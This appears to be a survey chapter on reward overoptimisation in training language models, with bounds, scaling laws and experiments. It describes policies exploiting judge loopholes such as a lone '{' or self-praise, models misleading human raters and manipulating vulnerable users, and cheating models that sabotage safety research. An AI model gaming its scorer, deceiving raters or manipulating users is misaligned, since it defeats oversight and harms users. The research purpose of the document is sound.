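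However, the theorem only shows that such policies exist. The reference policy would produce a response from the bottom row about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so training that learns from samples would be very unlikely to find one. Scores with a fixed maximum, such as a rubric total or the probability of YES, can't have heavy tails.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for text with unusually high scores. The best they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They did not search every possible text, so larger errors could exist elsewhere.

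If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. Overoptimisation still happens with real reward models, so light tails can't be enough to prevent it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, and they give an example in which quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer is exactly right about responses with quality above 1 or below −1. For the rest, its errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

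Keeping only responses that score above 1 gives an average quality of 0.74. Raising the cutoff to 3 lowers the average to 0.34, because most of the responses that remain are middling ones whose scores were inflated by error. Average quality can therefore rise and then fall as the cutoff increases, even when the error is light-tailed and unbiased at every level of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises Goodhart's law without assuming that error is independent of quality.

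### How much information does a safe proxy need?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent so capable that it always finds the best policy for its proxy. They score whole outcomes, so the reward need not be a sum over steps. They start from the idea that incompetence is fairly safe. A robot with random controls falls over, while a superintelligent robot that maximises a random score may rearrange the world to do so. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, V, which lies between the performance of those two robots.

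They proved a lower bound on how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain to stay above that threshold:

bits ≥ (1/a) × KL(V, q)

Here *q* is the average true reward from maximising a random score, plus half its standard deviation. The KL divergence is between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and q. The attainability *a* is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that an agent aiming for the most attainable outcome can bring it about. The factor 1/a appears because any given safe outcome may be impossible, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

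If V is 0.5, q is 0.01 and *a* is one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits. For comparison, a ranking of nine responses contains at most 18.5 bits, so the rankings for InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts contained at most 0.6 million bits. A scorer built from a language model also gets information about human preferences from the model's pretraining text. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind, with millions or billions of outcomes that each take terabytes to specify.

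Those numbers depend on the assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, learning that one clean kitchen is good reveals nothing about the same kitchen with a cup moved an inch, but a learned scorer is meant to generalise between such cases. Marklund and colleagues therefore proved a second version of the bound, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. This version depends on the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. They argue that this chance may be just as small, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A capable robot can surely reach some version of a clean kitchen. If it could do so half the time, the bound in the example would fall from 2.3 million bits to fewer than five.

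The theorem also assumes that engineers set the proxy before the agent learns about its environment and never correct it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that today's systems usually stop learning before release and may not be maximising anything by then. They also prove that even very little information can produce a better result than an uninformed policy if the agent's capabilities are limited by the right amount. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

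### The proxy compression hypothesis

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader explanation, the proxy compression hypothesis. A scorer compresses a complicated human goal into a simple signal, so very different behaviours can get the same score. For example, a flawed scorer may give a valid proof and an invented one the same mark. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards whichever behaviour gets a high score most easily. The policy and scorer also adapt to each other, which can make the scorer's blind spots permanent.

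Under the KL-penalised objective, two responses with the same score keep the same relative probability as in the reference policy, so equal scores alone can't explain reward hacking. The invented proof becomes more likely relative to the valid one only if it scores higher or is easier to find during training. The proxy in the triangle fails because it gives washing too little weight. Reducing a goal to one number isn't the essential problem, since the household's true reward is also one number.

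Ye and colleagues found evidence against the claim about adaptation. Their student drifted into very long answers only when they froze the discriminator. Wang and colleagues say only that adaptation often preserves blind spots, so one counterexample doesn't refute them. But the hypothesis doesn't predict when adaptation will remove a blind spot rather than preserve it, and an engineer would need to know that before deciding whether to keep training the scorer.

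## How much optimisation can a learned scorer bear?

Goodhart's law explains how quality can fall while a score rises, but not how far an engineer can optimise a policy against a particular scorer before that happens. To find out, researchers need a second measure of quality that is not used in training.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers optimised several policies against the same reward model to different degrees, then asked people to compare the resulting summaries with existing ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

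Human labels are too expensive for hundreds of such measurements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced human labellers with a gold evaluator, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair always counted as the preferred one. They trained scorers with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each scorer, using either best-of-n or PPO, and plotted that scorer's rating and the gold rating against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

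In this design the gold evaluator is right by definition, so the experiment measures the harm from learning the labels imperfectly but not any harm from labels that don't match what people want. One of the paper's examples shows the difference. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 picked the usual answer, "A sponge", best-of-100 picked a description of a tornado, and best-of-30,000 picked an answer about potholes. The gold evaluator scored the pothole answer higher than the sponge, at 0.55 against 0.48.

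### The KL divergence of best-of-n

For best-of-n, the drift from the starting policy follows from n alone, provided that no two responses get the same score. Replace each response with its percentile *u*, the share of the policy's responses that score lower. A single attempt is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The best of n attempts falls below *u* only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

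KL = E[log(n·uⁿ⁻¹)] = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u].

The probability that −log u exceeds some *t* is the probability that *u* is below e^(−t), which is e^(−nt). That is an exponential distribution with mean 1/n, so E[log u] = −1/n and

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper bound when responses can repeat. Suppose the kitchen robot is equally likely to wash the dishes or leave them. Best-of-1,000 practically always finds an attempt in which the robot washes them, so the probability of washing rises from one half to nearly one. The true divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9. The formula is nearly exact for long texts, because a language model rarely writes the same page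 twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to models with continuous outputs.

### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold score once they expressed it in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data and depend on the scorer. Roughly, α measures how much the scorer helps at first, and β measures how quickly its errors offset that help.

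The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gain there is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the curve peaks at d = 2 with a gain of 1. The paper labels a plot of predicted maximum scores with α/(2β), but that is the position of the peak, not its height.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Attempts needed | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
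| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

With these made-up coefficients, best-of-22,000 is no better than best-of-6. But best-of-16 carries little risk, because best-of-n needs an impractical amount of compute long before n is large enough to erase all of its gains.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000. They then ran best-of-n up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a close fit to old data. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope at d = 0 is infinite, so it can't be right at the start of training. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found both formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory.

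### What changes the peak

With larger scorers, the policy could be optimised further before its gold score began to fall. For reinforcement learning, α was about the same at every scorer size, but β fell as size increased. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is very sensitive to β. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d² = 7.4 nats to 20 nats and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79.

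More comparisons also helped, but less predictably. Scorers of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times did not raise it. The researchers could not find a clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the two scores. This is weak evidence against the idea that a more capable policy exploits a scorer sooner, since the comparison covers only two sizes, both small by 2026 standards.

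These results don't give engineers a safe number of nats to aim for. In OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, Hilton and Gao report that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before quality began to fall. But reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the score. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the small scorer's rating instead of KL divergence, though reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak gold score.

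A KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping it by hand would, but did not raise the gold score a policy reached at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Gold evaluators for rubric training

Researchers now use the same design with language models as judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, was the gold evaluator. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts with physician-written rubrics.

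The gold score and the training judge's score both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to an average of 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The fall was much steeper on science questions, from 67.5% to about 46%.

Yang and colleagues rely on the shape of the two judges' score curves as evidence of reward hacking, because a gap between the curves could just mean that one judge is stricter. A judge that always scores ten points too low produces a lower curve, but can't make it fall while the other rises. The argument fails if the gold evaluator's errors change along with the policy, for instance if it scores bulleted summaries lower than doctors would and the policy writes more and more of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and looked for other signs of hacking. They found that the policy's answers became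 more uniform and template-like late in training.

Mahmoud and colleagues relied less on a single gold evaluator by using their panel of three models from different companies. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier on medical prompts, that share rose from 39% to 65%, so most of the policy's new credit was undeserved by the end. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

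The results on HealthBench, which was not used for training, followed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger verifier had reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. That run may have stopped before its peak, so it doesn't show that the stronger verifier can withstand unlimited optimisation.

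### Methods without a separate scorer

The original form of DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so there is no separate scorer for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found the same rise and fall in performance, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" describes experiments in which language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained on 92,000 comparisons of summaries. The training methods were DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4, the gold evaluator, compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence grew, the policies' win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the best policy appeared after only a quarter of one pass through the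 data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula did. The results therefore support d as the right measure of drift but don't show which formula in d is correct.

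Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the decline comes from responses that nobody compared. Suppose a dataset has two comparisons, one in which response A beats B and one in which B beats A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest when the trained policy does too. This holds whether each gets one half or each gets almost nothing and the rest goes to response C, which does not appear in the data. DPO does have a scorer, the ratio between the trained policy's probabilities and the reference policy's, and its errors on unseen responses pass directly into the policy.

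### How much improvement can M comparisons buy?

Gao and colleagues had left open how the limit depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer this with a bound on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence, and M is the number of comparisons. The theory assumes a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any given response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The engineer picks the pairs to compare without knowing the rewards, and the starting policy doesn't depend on them either, so its average reward is the mean of the bell curve.

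The proof bounds the gain twice, once by K and once by M. For the first bound, it uses a standard inequality. If a policy moves K nats from the starting policy, then for any quantity f,

E_new[f] ≤ K + log E_start[exp(f)].

Take f to be t times the reward's distance above the mean, for some positive number t. Under the starting policy the reward follows the bell curve, for which the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

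gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This bound applies even to a perfect scorer, because it concerns only how far the policy may move. It grows in proportion to √K, as the fitted best-of-n curve does at first.

The second bound ignores K. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and an average of at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The labels reveal nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best suitable response among those compared. Let Z be that response's distance above the mean, or zero if none is above it. Since exp(tZ) is no larger than 1 plus the sum of the same exponential over all the candidates,

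E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Choosing t in the same way then gives the bound σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both bounds hold, so the smaller one sets the limit.

Suppose σ is 1 and K is large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons | Maximum gain, p = 1 | Maximum gain, p = 0.001 |
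|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77 | 1.26 |
| 300,000 | 5.16 | 3.58 |

Using 500 times as much data raises the maximum gain by a factor of only 1.37 when p is 1. Doubling the maximum gain of 3.77 would take about a trillion comparisons. When p is 0.001, so that few of the compared responses are relevant to any one prompt, the same increase in data raises the maximum by a factor of 2.85. Collecting more comparisons therefore helps most when the existing ones are mostly irrelevant to the prompts that matter.

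The bound also suggests how far to optimise. If p = 1, moving the policy more than 7.1 nats is pointless with 600 comparisons, as is moving it more than 13.3 nats with 300,000.

When K and M are large, a policy can achieve at least about 1/√2 of the maximum gain the bound allows. Aouad and colleagues do this by picking about √(2M) responses, comparing every pair, and choosing the highest-ranked suitable response. Random mistakes in the labels don't change the general result, because a response's rank can still be inferred from its share of wins after enough comparisons.

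However, the theorem does not imply that quality will fall. In the construction that nearly reaches the bound, the scorer gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons. Optimising harder against this scorer can't lower the expected true reward, and the gain levels off. The measured curves must therefore fall because their scorers are worse than this ideal.

### Testing the new formula

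Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator and scorers of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to test how the gain depends on M. They trained the scorers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. They also tried reweighting the samples by exp(score/β), which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty.

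They then fitted a straight line to the peak gold score as a function of √(log M). Without label noise, r² was between 0.970 and 0.992 across the three scorer sizes and both methods. For the smallest scorer with best-of-n, r² was only 0.803 for a line in √M and 0.571 for a line in M. Gains in peak gold score therefore slow sharply as data accumulates.

The evidence for the square root is weaker. For that smallest scorer, a line in log M had an r² of 0.990, against 0.992 for √(log M). With random mistakes in a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951. Such close results are expected, because the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If they start and end at the same points, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. For the larger scorers without label noise, however, the square root fitted better by a statistically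 significant margin.

The fits also don't test the size of the bound, because each line had a free slope and intercept. Best-of-8,192 uses at most 8 nats of KL. If p were 1, K would set the limit from about 1,500 comparisons onwards, and the bound would stop rising. The measured peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. Real scorers can be far below the bound, so this doesn't contradict the theorem, but it means an engineer can't calculate a safe KL budget from M alone. They would first have to estimate p, which represents how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.

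Like the first bound by Marklund and colleagues, the theory assumes that rewards are independent, which rules out generalisation between similar responses. But all the test prompts were new to the scorers, so any improvement on them had to come from such generalisation. The gold scores weren't bell-shaped either, as low scores spread further from the average than high ones for all four prompts the researchers examined.

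The experiment also did not train a policy. Best-of-n and reweighting can only choose among responses that the starting policy already writes, while reinforcement learning can produce responses that the starting policy would almost never write. The labels all came from a model, and the mistakes in the noisy runs were random. People's mistakes often follow a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers, and a scorer trained on more comparisons would learn that pattern more accurately.

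Finally, the theory assumes that engineers choose all the comparisons in advance, but they can instead collect new ones on the policy's latest responses and retrain the scorer. If α and β stay the same across rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting a run into k such rounds adds βd·log k to the final gold score. In simulations with a gold evaluator, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

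## Which flaws in a scorer does a policy find first?

A language model that marks mathematics may accept a lone "{" as a correct answer. It can have a dozen flaws of this kind, but a policy trained on its marks tends to exploit only one or two. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted before training which flaw the policy would exploit first.

### Exposure

A policy gradient can reinforce a trick only if the policy produces it and the scorer rewards it. Lyu and colleagues therefore measure two rates for each pattern of bad answer. The propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern. The false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as correct. If the policy writes N responses per training step, then

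exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate.

This is the expected number of rewarded responses of that kind per step at the start of training. The false-positive rates in the table come from a real judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The propensities are made up, and N is 256.

| The whole answer is | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| { | 2% | 0.69 | 3.5 |
| Thought process: | 0.5% | 0.86 | 1.1 |

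The policy would collect rewards for "{" about three times as fast as for "Thought process:", even though the judge accepts "Thought process:" more often. An engineer who tested only the judge would therefore worry more about "Thought process:".

### Predicting the first exploit

To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with GRPO. The only reward came from a judge that compared each answer with a reference answer. They used seven judges and 14 patterns, including random characters, fake system messages and bare claims that the answer is correct.

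The original policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers trained it to produce them more often. They made three versions by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This varied how likely the policy was to produce each pattern, while each judge's flaws stayed the same.

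The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, each of which lasted 300 steps. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in two, and in five runs it had neither.

A judge's general accuracy did not predict whether policies would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.933 for the model it was fine-tuned from. But it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. Policies exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs on hard problems, and the original model in one of three.

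Exposure also predicted roughly when the policy would start exploiting a pattern. Doubling the exposure about halved the number of steps before exploitation began, and in the main runs the policy never started exploiting a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

With 14 patterns planted at once, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were junk, so Lyu and colleagues ran six more tests with only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six tests. The false-positive rate alone would have predicted the wrong pattern in four of them, and propensity alone in the other two.

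A policy may later replace the first exploit it finds with another. In both runs with the two patterns in the table, "Thought process:" eventually replaced "{". GRPO compares each response with the rest of its group. Once most of the group consists of "{", the average mark is close to 0.69, and an answer that the judge accepts 86% of the time beats that average. A pattern with a higher false-positive rate can therefore replace the first one, as long as the policy still produces it occasionally.

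When the researchers repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the first pattern the policy had exploited, the policy exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the first.

### Why hard problems are riskier

The policy exploited the scorer only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on easy problems, which the original policy had solved five to seven times.

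The explanation lies in how GRPO calculates advantages. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight responses, each accepted response has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. The formula gives 1.8 for hard problems and 0.7 for easy ones, so training reinforces a successful trick more than twice as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one.

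On easy problems, a string also has to be accepted more often before training reinforces it. Suppose a judge accepts some string half the time. Training makes the string more common on a hard problem, where the policy's usual acceptance rate is 21%, but suppresses it on an easy problem, where the usual rate is 64%.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers planted the patterns. Even if a judge had accepted every pattern that the original policy produced, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03. At that rate, it would take over 8,000 steps to collect 234 rewards, the fewest that the first patterns to spread had collected before the researchers counted them as exploited. The experiments therefore show which flaw a policy exploits first when it already produces several of the patterns often enough to exploit them, but not how it reaches that point in ordinary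 training. An audit of this kind also covers only the patterns that its designers list, and a larger policy may find others.

### Flaws that go along with good answers

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in the scorer. In their training environment, CHERRL, one judge marks each response against a rubric and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a particular feature. The feature can be certain words, a set format, a blessing, or praise of the response itself. The researchers record the first judge's mark separately, so they can see when the policy starts to exploit the bonus.

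A policy with 4 billion parameters was trained on prompts from VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, which consists of medical questions.

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
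| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature is more common in good answers during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers contained a blessing and 10% of the others did, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.11, for a ratio of about 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in worse answers.

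For both sets of prompts, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher. This is weak evidence, because two sets of three would both fall in this order by chance one time in 36. A plausible reason for the pattern is that training for quality also makes the common features of good answers more frequent, so the policy soon produces them often enough to learn about the bonus. Self-praise tended to come with worse answers, so the part of the reward for quality discouraged it.

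The policy did not hack the scorer in two other settings, blessings on VerInstruct and the set format on HealthBench. The bonus was just as large there, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy hardly ever produced those features. If so, the result is consistent with the role of exposure, since a scorer's flaw has no effect on training until the policy produces an output that triggers it.

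A trick that is hard to perform spreads slowly even after the policy has found it. After hacking began, most features became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps, but the set format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses. The original policy used that format only 66% of the time when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The researchers also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking without seeing the separate marks. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Simpler monitors, which judged each step on its own, missed three of the six.

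### Tricks that work on other judges

The hacking made the policies worse. With the self-praise bonus, the policy trained on VerInstruct scored 23.7 on a separate test of following instructions, down from 31.7 before training. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark marked by a language model, it scored 10.5, slightly above its original 10.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may reward the same tricks.

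*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which a policy trained on scores from a judge that reasons before grading did very well on a later version of Arena-Hard. One of the policy's methods was to restate the user's request as a list of specific requirements that its own answer then met, which could make a competing answer look incomplete.

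Exploits learned against one judge only sometimes work on another. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), exploits learned against two judges partly worked on a judge from another model family, while those learned against a third hardly worked on it. An engineer who uses a second language model as the gold evaluator can't assume that exploits learned against the first will fail on it.

### How verifiers misread a rubric

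The patterns in Lyu and colleagues' study were crude, but a verifier that grades against a rubric can make subtler mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues studied these in the medical runs already described. The panel of three models rejected a growing share of the criteria newly credited by the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, but not of those newly credited by the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Results were similar on science prompts, where the rejected share rose from 63% to 75% under the weak verifier and stayed between 19% and 28% under the strong one.

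Using a larger policy made little difference. For policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of undeserved new credit on medical prompts started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points under the weak verifier.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain why the verifier was wrong in each of 53,447 cases, then sorted the explanations into three kinds. The examples below are invented and use the earlier case of a person on a blood thinner who asks about ibuprofen.

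| Verifier's mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gives full credit when only part of a criterion is met | 36.0% | The criterion asks for three warning signs of bleeding, and the response gives one |
| Credits something the response only implies | 34.6% | The response says to be careful but never mentions bleeding |
| Accepts something related but different | 29.4% | The response warns of stomach ache instead of bleeding |

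The weak verifier gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Lyu and colleagues' policies, however, typically settled on a single string. The difference is probably that every prompt here has its own rubric, so no single string can satisfy them all, and the policy instead learns a vague, wide-ranging style that earns a little undeserved credit on almost every prompt.

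### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the prompt and have the policy write ten responses. They then calculate how probable the same responses are under the policy with and without the rubric in the prompt. The self-internalization gap is

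average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with it.

If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Closing the gap is worthwhile because the panel gave even the untrained medical policy 0.75 out of 1 when that policy had the rubric, far more than any policy scored without it.

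In all four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). Under the weak verifier, the gap stopped improving partway through training, while the verifier's own score kept rising almost to the end. An engineer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training.

The benefit was modest in the weak-verifier medical runs. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the best gap lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, while stopping at the highest training score lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

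### When the rubric is the flaw

Even a perfect verifier would reward whatever the rubric rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the final policy from the strong-verifier medical run with the untrained model. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

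| Quality, marked from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. The rubrics seem to have encouraged this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded including something and less than 9% rewarded avoiding something. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every false or irrelevant thing it might add. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell slightly.

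These results may exaggerate the damage. The judges without the rubric were still told to count false claims and to mark down long answers that got several things wrong. The same policy had improved on HealthBench, though HealthBench's rubrics also mostly reward including things. Only doctors reading the answers could settle which judges were right. The researchers also trained just one policy in each setting.

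The self-internalization gap did not reveal this problem. It kept improving until the end of the strong-verifier runs, as expected of a measure that uses the rubric to define what the policy should learn.

### People have exploitable flaws too

Human raters can be fooled even when they can see the whole answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people checked a language model's answers from before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on a question-answering task, which is worse than guessing, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks. Training made people approve of the answers more, and accept wrong ones more often, without necessarily making the answers more correct.

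The model had learned to produce whatever earned a high reward, including convincing wrong answers, though nobody had trained it to mislead people. When the researchers trained with a more accurate reward, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

A policy can also learn which users to manipulate. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate the vulnerable users, even when these were only 2% of users, and behaved well with everyone else.

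Average exposure can understate the risk from a trick that works only on some users. If a trick works on 2% of users, its average false-positive rate is at most 2%. But if the policy can identify those users, it can use the trick only on them, and the trick's success rate could then be close to 100%. An audit would have to measure exposure separately for each group that the policy can recognise.

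Audiences can also reward deception. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), language models competed for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users.

| Setting | Gain in success | Growth in bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

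This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The audiences were language models, so the figures are weak evidence of how much real people would reward the same behaviour.

### Does reward hacking spread to other behaviour?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated ways, for instance by sabotaging safety research. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault produces much broader ones. The models in that study exploited ordinary test code, not a learned scorer. The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues, which proposed the proxy compression hypothesis, distinguishes exploiting a judge's blind spots from tampering with the tests or tools.

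Attempts to repeat the result on open models have had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models on coding tasks whose tests had known loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to use them, despite instructions not to. The average rate of misbehaviour on other evaluations was only 4.0% to 6.4% in the worst of these runs.

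In a second version, the models learned about the flaws from made-up documents before reinforcement learning. The two that went on to cheat had average misbehaviour rates of 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of that came from a single test, in which a model could frame a human colleague to gain influence. One model did so 65% of the time. But the documents alone had already made some models behave worse before they learned to cheat, so cheating doesn't explain all of the misbehaviour.

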